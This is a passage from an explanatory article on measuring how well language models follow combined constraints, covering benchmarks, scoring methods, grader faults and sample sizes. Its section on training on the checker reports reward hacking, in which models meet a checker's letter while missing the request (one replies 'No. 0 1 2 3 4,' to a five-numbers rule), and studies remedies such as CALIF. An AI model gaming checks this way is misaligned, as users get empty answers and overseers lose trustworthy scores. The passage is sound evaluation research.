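1 − sum of the failure rates ≤ joint success ≤ lowest single success rate

If a model follows each of ten constraints 90% of the time, it could follow all ten together anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, or about 35% if the constraints are independent. The average accuracy per constraint is 90% in every case, which is why IFEval reports accuracy for whole prompts as well as for single instructions.

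*When Instructions Multiply* tested whether failures are independent. It added one to ten compatible instructions to the same writing tasks and predicted how often models would follow all of them by multiplying the success rates for each instruction. The predictions for ten instructions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when those rates came from prompts with only one instruction, but by 2 points when they came from prompts with all ten. Failures were therefore close to independent, but each instruction was harder to follow when others were present.

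Combining constraints can drastically reduce compliance. In a companion test on Python code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines under a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when it was given five others as well. One of those five required a copyright licence notice, whose long sentences may have broken the line limit.

Evaluators who give partial credit must also choose how to combine the scores. This table shows scores for four replies to the shop's customer. The length score uses LIFEBench's formula for an upper limit, coverage is the share of the five steps present, and order is the share of pairs of steps in the right order.

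| Reply | Length | Coverage | Order | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE, 60 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| ABCDE, 63 words | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| ABC, 60 words | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0 |
| EDCBA, 60 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean lets a good score make up for a bad one, so the fully reversed reply still gets 0.67. The geometric mean, which the plan compliance score for coding agents also uses, gives that reply zero. All-or-nothing scoring treats three extra words as harshly as a reversed plan. That is right if another program will reject the reply, but too strict for most human readers.

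If each constraint scores only 0 or 1, the geometric mean of a reply's scores equals its all-or-nothing score. An evaluator has to combine the scores within each reply before averaging over replies. If three constraints each have an overall pass rate of 90%, the geometric mean of those rates is also 90%, but the share of replies that meet all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

### When constraints collide

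The shop's constraints compete for the same 60 words. If a reply uses 15 words for each step, cutting it off at 60 words removes the length violation but lowers coverage from 5/5 to 4/5. Truncation always removes the last step first, even if that step matters most.

Suppose the shop's lawyers now require every reply to quote a 50-word refund rule in full. The other four steps just fit in the remaining ten words, with "Sorry. Order number?" before the rule and "Deadline: 30 days. Call 555 0100." after it. This reply obeys every constraint but would annoy almost any customer. If the rule were 55 words long, fitting everything in would be practically impossible, so a failure would not be evidence of poor controllability.

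An evaluator should therefore check that a combination is feasible before blaming the model. An easy first step is to compare the constraints in pairs. *When Instructions Multiply* mapped the conflicts among its 15 types of instruction, such as all capitals with all lower case, and combined only compatible ones. But comparing pairs can miss a conflict among three constraints. For example, the 55-word rule fits within the limit, and so do the other four steps, but the rule and the steps together exceed it.

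The surest way to show that constraints can all be met together is to find one output that passes every checker, then have a person confirm that it also does the task. In *ULTRABENCH*, Yun, Peng and Shang (2025) work backwards from a web text. They edit it to add features such as placeholders and highlighted sections, turn the features of the edited text into constraints, and use a program to confirm that the text meets them all. Failing to find a valid output is much weaker evidence that the constraints conflict, because the search may have been too short.

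*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested 15 models on 444 sets of constraints that had been proved impossible to satisfy together. No reply passed, which was a useful test of the checkers because any pass would have revealed a bug. The models were consistent in which constraints they broke. For example, they favoured prohibitions over requirements and natural prose over an imposed structure. A user whose constraints might conflict would do well to state which one matters most.

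### Seventy-five constraints at once

UltraBench prompts have about 75 constraints that a program can check and about five, such as theme and tone, that a model judge checks. GPT-4.1 met 80.3% of the program-checked constraints and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met 72.3%. None of the seven models in the main test met all of them on any prompt.

The zero is almost inevitable with this many constraints. If failures were independent, a model that met 80.3% of 75 constraints would meet all of them on fewer than one prompt in ten million. To pass half the prompts, it would need to meet each constraint about 99.1% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't separate a good model from a poor one here, and the average share of constraints met is more informative.

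The type of constraint made a large difference:

| Type of constraint | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as the number of paragraphs | 67.1% | 68.1% | 56.5% |
| Frequency, such as how often a letter appears | 69.2% | 71.6% | 63.8% |
| Format, such as valid JSON | 86.3% | 60.7% | 49.6% |
| Content, such as required names | 89.1% | 84.5% | 81.6% |
| Surface style, such as capitals and punctuation | 92.2% | 91.2% | 68.9% |

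The hardest type depends on the model. Yun and colleagues describe formatting as the hardest, but GPT-4.1 had more trouble with structure and frequency, which often require counting.

To study the effect of position, the researchers shuffled the constraints at random, so that hard ones were no more likely to come early than late. Three small models met later constraints more often than earlier ones. The effect was modest, with average accuracy ranging from roughly 69% to 73%. The models also gave more attention weight (the weight placed on earlier tokens) to the last third of the prompt, though this doesn't prove that attention caused the difference.

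Grouping related constraints helped more, raising GPT-4.1's average from 80.3% to 84.3%, mostly through better control of frequency. Spreading the constraints over several turns of conversation didn't help, and the small model Tulu-3.1-8B fell from 72.2% to 53.0% with three turns.

Newer models still often fail to meet combined constraints. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) tested models on conversations with several constraints. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check. On average, the 14 models met every constraint on 25.1% of tasks and met 37.5% of individual constraints. If constraints were met independently at that rate, even two would both be met only 14% of the time, so the failures evidently cluster in certain tasks and models. Goldstein and colleagues found that leading models such as GPT-5.5 do only slightly worse when other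 sections of a document have their own constraints, whereas smaller models keep getting worse.

### Obedience and mathematical reasoning

MathIF tests whether reasoning models obey constraints while solving mathematics problems. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, attached one to three constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to 420 problems ranging from primary school to competition level. They tested 23 models and recorded separately whether the reply met every constraint and whether the final answer was correct. These are five of the models:

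| Model | Every constraint met | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 52.9% | 31.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.6% | 44.0% | 44.3% |

Qwen3-14B was the most obedient of the 23 models. Constraints lowered correctness in 21 of them. The two exceptions, which are last in the table, met so few constraints that they may largely have ignored them.

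Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and obedience trade off against each other, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They point out that, in the four models they examined, fewer replies were both correct and obedient than were just one or the other. Low success rates would produce this pattern even without a trade-off. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was correct 36% of the time and obedient 22% of the time. If correctness and obedience were unrelated, 8% of its replies would be both, 28% only correct and 14% only obedient. Across the 23 models, those that solved more problems generally obeyed more constraints too.

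Their experiments are better evidence. Further training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on mathematics tests from 13.6% to 32.8%, but the share of MathIF prompts on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. They also made Qwen3-32B continue reasoning and repeated the constraints at the end of its reasoning. The share of prompts on which it met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Forcing a model to continue reasoning may disrupt the solution, so the repeated constraints may not explain the whole drop in correctness.

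A constraint can also make a problem harder, for example by requiring the answer in another language. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, designed a test that avoids this:

1. The model solves a task without constraints, and the evaluator keeps only the successes.
2. The evaluator derives five constraints from the correct answer, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure.
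3. The model tries the same task again with those constraints in the prompt.
4. The score is the share of the original successes that it repeats.

The first answer already met the constraints, so it must be possible to meet them all at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still kept only 91.4% of its successes, averaged over mathematics, factual questions that need several steps, and programming. GPT-4.1 mini kept 76.3%. When smaller models received just one constraint, length constraints lowered success the most on average. The models kept 77.2% of their successes with a length constraint and 85.0% with a structure constraint.

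Constraints explain only part of this loss. Qi and colleagues also rewrote the mathematics prompts to match the length of the constrained ones, but without adding constraints. The six models in that check lost about 5% of their successes, compared with 11% when the prompts had constraints. Roughly half the loss in mathematics therefore came from simply changing the prompt.

### Is the trade-off still there?

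Research from 2026 suggests that the trade-off depends on the model, its training and the kind of constraint. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tests the same models on IFEval with thinking on and off. With thinking on, five Qwen3 models met every constraint in a smaller share of prompts, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Thinking raised that share by 1.5 to 3.3 points in three Hunyuan models and made no difference in a fourth.

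These small averages combine larger gains and losses. In the Qwen3 models, thinking improved results by 5.3 points on constraints that involve counting or planning the whole answer, and worsened them by 8.5 points on constraints of exact form, where one stray character means failure. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so a split of this kind was bound to appear in those models, but it also appeared in the Hunyuan models. Much of the harm came from changes in answer length. Among pairs of answers of similar length, thinking lowered results on exact form by only about 2 points.

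Other studies found that obedience and ability can improve together. *ImpRIF* (2026) trained models on complex instructions and improved their mathematical reasoning as well. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) made Qwen3-32B better at following instructions about its own thinking without a significant loss in mathematics, whereas every comparison method sacrificed one or the other. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) reversed the instructions on questions that models could already answer. The smallest models nearly always gave the usual correct answer, but larger models followed the reversed instructions more often as size increased.

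Training can still improve one kind of obedience while weakening another. After Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model on UltraBench texts, the share of program-checked constraints it met rose from 70.8% to 75.9%, but its score on theme, style and tone fell from 83.0% to 58.5%.

None of these studies repeats MathIF with the leading models of late 2026. The evidence is against the idea that smarter models always obey less, but constraints can reduce the quality of some answers. For example, removing MA-Bench's word cap raised most models' scores, and length feedback made some explanations worse.

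### The length-instructed win rate

Some evaluators combine obedience and quality in one number. The length-instructed win rate, from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, works like this:

1. The baseline for each prompt is the answer that set its limit, the shortest of three that strong models wrote without one.
2. The model under test answers the same prompt with the limit stated.
3. If its answer is too long, it loses automatically.
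4. Otherwise, a model judge compares it with the baseline. The judge doesn't see the limit.

The score is the share of prompts on which the tested model wins. Human and machine judges are known to prefer longer answers, so a model can gain in an ordinary comparison by writing more. This score corrects for that bias because any answer over the length limit loses. An earlier remedy, which adjusts the win rate statistically for length, can be gamed. The researchers moved one model's adjusted score between 23% and 29% by changing only the length limits in the prompts.

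The baseline is exactly as long as the limit allows, so an answer that obeys the limit is never longer than the baseline and is often shorter. A judge that favours length will therefore still tend to mark down brief answers, even when they obey the limit.

The win rate also hides why a model lost. Because every over-long answer loses, it is a product:

win rate = share of answers within the limit × win rate among those answers

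Dividing the published win rate by the share within the limit recovers the second factor, shown in the last column:

| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
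| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large have almost the same win rate for opposite reasons. GPT-4 Turbo wrote better answers but broke the length limit on half the prompts, while Mistral Large mostly kept to the limit but usually lost on quality. Llama-3-70B-Instruct leads overall, but GPT-4o leads among answers within the limit. The figures in the last column need some caution because each covers a different set of prompts, and a model may keep to the limit mainly on the easier ones.

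In *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 revise its answers to meet a length limit. A program reported how many words to add or delete, and the model tried again up to 15 times. The share of answers within the limit rose from 37.2% to 99.2%, and the win rate rose from 30.2% to 92.0%. Among answers within the limit, the win rate rose only from 81% to 93%, so about 50 of the 62 points gained came from meeting the limit rather than from better writing.

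The combined score is suitable when an over-long answer is worthless. When a few extra words are only a nuisance, it is better to report obedience and quality separately, and to judge the quality of over-long answers too. The length-instructed win rate ignores the quality of those answers, so it can't show whether the extra words improved them.

Separate percentages for obedience and helpfulness don't show how many replies are both. If 70% of the shop's replies obey every constraint and 70% are helpful, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Publishing four counts (obedient and helpful, only obedient, only helpful, neither) gives the exact share and lets readers decide how heavily to penalize a broken limit.

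## What can make the scores misleading?

An obedience score can mislead if the test contains faulty prompts or tries only one version of each request, if the grader is unreliable, or if the model has trained on the same kind of check. Even a sound test can mislead if it includes too few outputs.

### Faulty prompts and checkers

A model can follow a prompt exactly and still fail if the test is faulty. In December 2025, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* reported such cases from an audit of IFEval. One prompt asked for at least four hashtags, but the checker accepted only the letters a to z, so it couldn't count "#" signs. Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker was set to require fewer than six, so a reply that followed the prompt would fail and one that didn't could pass. A third asked the model to repeat a request word for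 word and avoid commas, although the request contained commas.

The published list of reworded prompts covers 49 of the 541, or 9%. Most changes are minor. In 29 cases, the prompt asked for all capitals or all lower case without saying that the reply had to be in English, which the checker assumed. But even a few bad prompts matter when scores are close to the maximum. The original test had six prompts whose constraints the researchers considered incompatible, while the top two models on the corrected test were only two prompts apart, at 95.9% and 95.6%.

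The best remedy is to read each prompt beside the code that grades it. The researchers partly automated this by giving GPT-5 mini the prompt and the checker's code and settings, then asking whether the test was valid. It caught 898 of the 900 errors they planted, though accidental errors may be harder to spot.

The checker's code needs testing too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means feeding a checker many odd inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. It also recommends comparing a strict and a permissive version of the checker and reading the cases where they disagree. Its experiments cover mathematics, tool calls and program code, but the method would also suit the shop's 60-word checker. Useful inputs would include an empty reply, a reply of exactly 61 words, and a long reply with hyphens in place of spaces.

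### Small changes to the prompt

A model that passes one prompt may fail a close variant. To measure this, the researchers who audited IFEval built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each original prompt:

- Three reword the prompt without changing what it asks for.
- Three add a compatible constraint that doesn't count towards the score.
- Three change the constraint or the task slightly, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

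Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which a model passes all ten prompts. Across 46 models, it ranged from 22.2% to 78.4%. For three of the four models in a separate check and for GPT-5, which had the highest score, the results look like this:

| Model | Original prompt | All ten prompts in the group | Same prompt, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | not tested |
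| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 34.8% | 53.0% |

The last column shows that part of the drop does not come from the variants. Even when the prompt stays the same, ten correct answers in a row are harder to get than one because the model's output varies randomly. Rewording alone also did little harm. Llama-3.3-70B passed the original and all three rewordings 88.9% of the time, only three points below its score on the original. The changed constraints can be harder than the originals, since "around 450 words" allows a narrower range of lengths than "at least 400". The measure therefore mixes sensitivity to wording with ordinary difficulty.

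It can still change a ranking. Gemma-3-27B came 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

Length limits were among the less stable constraints. Six strong models averaged 89.7% on prompts with a word-count constraint, but passed all ten prompts in only 63.3% of the groups. For prompts with required keywords, the figures were 98.0% and 89.7%. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many replies fail. Any reply that met the first limit would also meet the second, so the task was no harder, and the failures must come from the model writing a different reply.

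An evaluator can address this by testing several versions of each prompt and reporting both the average score and the share of prompts for which every version passes. A team with a reliable checker can also generate several replies and send one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B beat Llama-3.3-70B's single-attempt score on reliable@10.

### Results that depend on the grader

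*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) ran 12 systems on the same prompts and graded them with the same classifiers. The systems control sentiment, topic or keywords, and most build on models that are now very old, but the grading problems are general.

For sentiment, a system called GeDi scored 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0% with three different classifiers, while another system, Prior CTG, scored between 92.3% and 92.8% with all three. A researcher who used only one classifier could therefore have ranked either system first. The ranking also depends on how the classifiers are combined. Averaging their scores puts Prior CTG first and GeDi third, while a majority vote puts GeDi first and Prior CTG third.

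A classifier's accuracy on a standard test doesn't guarantee that it grades generated text well. The three topic classifiers each correctly labelled about 94% or 95% of a collection of news articles, but they gave one system, PPLM, scores of 68.6%, 65.9% and 81.9% for the same texts.

Lorandi and Belz also compared their results with the originally published ones wherever the test set matched:

| System | Property | Published | Rerun |
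|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| CAT-PAW | sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| BOLT | sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| DExperts | sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup | sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Prior CTG | topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| CAT-PAW | topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five scores fell and three rose, and the published scores correlated only weakly with the new ones (0.31). Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do.

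Some of the reruns look doubtful too. With two possible sentiments, a system unaffected by the instruction would score about 50%, and DExperts scored about that with every classifier. Another system, Multi CTG, scored 50.1% on sentiment, 24.9% on topic (with four options) and 12.5% on both together, almost exactly what chance would give. The controls may never have taken effect in those two reruns. Comparing each score with chance is a quick way to catch such faults.

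Scores also depend on the test set. PPLM and CAT-PAW supported only one of the four topics, science and technology, which all the systems handled best. Their topic scores therefore aren't comparable with those of systems that had to handle all four. CAT-PAW's topic score was 76.5% on one set of 35 prompts, but 62.0% averaged over all four test sets.

Model judges have similar problems. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* compared its judge, GPT-4o mini, with two human experts on 250 replies. The judge's agreement with a human was 0.82, compared with 0.94 between the humans. If these figures are shares of identical verdicts, the judge disagreed with a human three times as often as the humans disagreed with each other, though the paper describes the judge as highly reliable. A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Goldstein and colleagues' judge,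 for example, accepted more than half of the replies that humans had failed.

The separate tests of judges in *SEQUOR* avoid this problem but have their own weakness. For each of 500 pairs of a task and a constraint, models wrote one answer that met the constraint and one that deliberately broke it, and the researchers checked only some of the answers by hand. Deliberate violations are probably more obvious than accidental ones, so a judge that does well on this test could still overlook answers that only narrowly break a constraint.

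Using the same model as writer and judge can also make scores misleading. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something to a given criterion and then judge whether their own output met it. They adjusted the scores for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than guessing. When the task was to give a right answer for a wrong reason, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. High agreement doesn't necessarily mean the judgments are right, because on medical questions the models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed. These tests concern concepts, not output constraints, but they are a good reason to check any self-graded score against human labels.

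### Training on the checker

Training can raise a benchmark score by much more than it improves obedience in general. Li and colleagues trained two small models on 433 IFEval prompts and tested them on the other 108, as well as on IFBench, whose constraint types are different. These are the shares of prompts followed in full:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
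|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2% | 90.7% | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6% | 88.0% | 22.5% | 36.4% |

Most of Qwen's improvement was on familiar constraint types. Llama improved more on IFBench than on IFEval, so gains can carry over to unfamiliar types, but a test can only show this if it holds back types of constraint as well as prompts.

Training on more varied constraints helps a model follow new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for passing checks on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

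Leading models can also pass a check while missing its purpose. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, used three strong models to judge how well IFBench replies answered the underlying request. Models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an answer, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This got full marks from the checker but 2.00 out of 10 from the judges, who gave the same model's answer 9.33 without the constraint. Some constraints make a good answer harder to write, but having to include five numbers hardly does.

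Yoon and colleagues then trained small models in five configurations, using either the checker's reward alone or their own method, CALIF. It works like this:

1. Before training, the model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without.
2. A program computes how probable the model finds each answer as a reply to the request alone. The constrained answer normally sets a lower bound and the unconstrained answer an upper bound.
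3. During training, a reply earns the share of constraints it meets, plus a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one and its own probability lies between the bounds.
4. A reply below the lower bound gets no bonus, and a reply above the upper bound gets no reward at all.

The probability is an average over the reply's *n* tokens:

average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the request, p₂ is the probability of the second given the request and the first token, and so on. The upper bound is needed because repetitive text is very predictable, so without it a model could get the bonus by repeating itself.

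| Average over five configurations | IFBench prompts followed in full | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Checker's reward only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but lost more than half of the gain in obedience. Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added a reward for general answer quality. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) is stricter and rewards a reply only if it passes every check and a model judge decides that it fulfils the intent of the instruction. Such a judge adds computation during training, and a model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses too.

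### Too few independent outputs

A model with no violations in a test may still break the limit occasionally. If its true violation rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no violations in 50 independent outputs is (1 − *p*)^50. This falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

A model with no violations in 50 outputs could still have a true violation rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. GPT-6 Astra had such a record under MA-Bench's 3,000-word cap. Claude Sonnet 5 had no violations in 30 briefs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 9.5%. If 20 models each broke the limit 5% of the time, about four would still show no violations after 30 outputs each.

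These calculations assume that the outputs are independent, which they often aren't. The 35-prompt test set that Lorandi and Belz used for sentiment yields 210 texts per system, because each prompt has two target sentiments and three random seeds, but there are still only 35 different openings. Similarly, if a model writes ten briefs from the same documents, a packet that tempts it to write too much will probably affect all ten. A common approximation for the number of independent outputs is:

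effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of outputs, *m* is the number from each source, and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same source. Suppose 50 briefs come from five source packets, with ten briefs each. If ρ is 0.5, the 50 briefs provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and finding no violations is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 28%. If ρ is 1, they provide as much information as five, and the upper limit is 45%. The data can't be used to estimate ρ if no output has a violation, because every result is the same. It is therefore better to add source packets than to generate more outputs from each one.

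Chance also affects comparisons between models. A score of 90% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. When two models answer the same prompts, counting the prompts that only one of them passed is more informative. If model A alone passed 20 and model B alone passed 8, their scores would differ by only 2.2 points. But two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time, so A is probably better.

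### What to report

A report of obedience scores should state:

- the exact prompts, including any standing instructions, and how many versions of each the evaluator tried
- the checker's code, or the judge's name, version and instructions, including what counts as a word or a match
- how often the grader wrongly passed and wrongly failed replies that people had labelled
- whether the score is an average or requires every constraint, and which outputs it leaves out (incomplete texts, for example, in an order score)
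- what the model scores when the prompt doesn't mention the constraint
- how well the same replies answered the request
- whether the model trained on these types of constraint or with this checker, if known
- the number of outputs, the number of separate prompts and source documents behind them, and the margin of error
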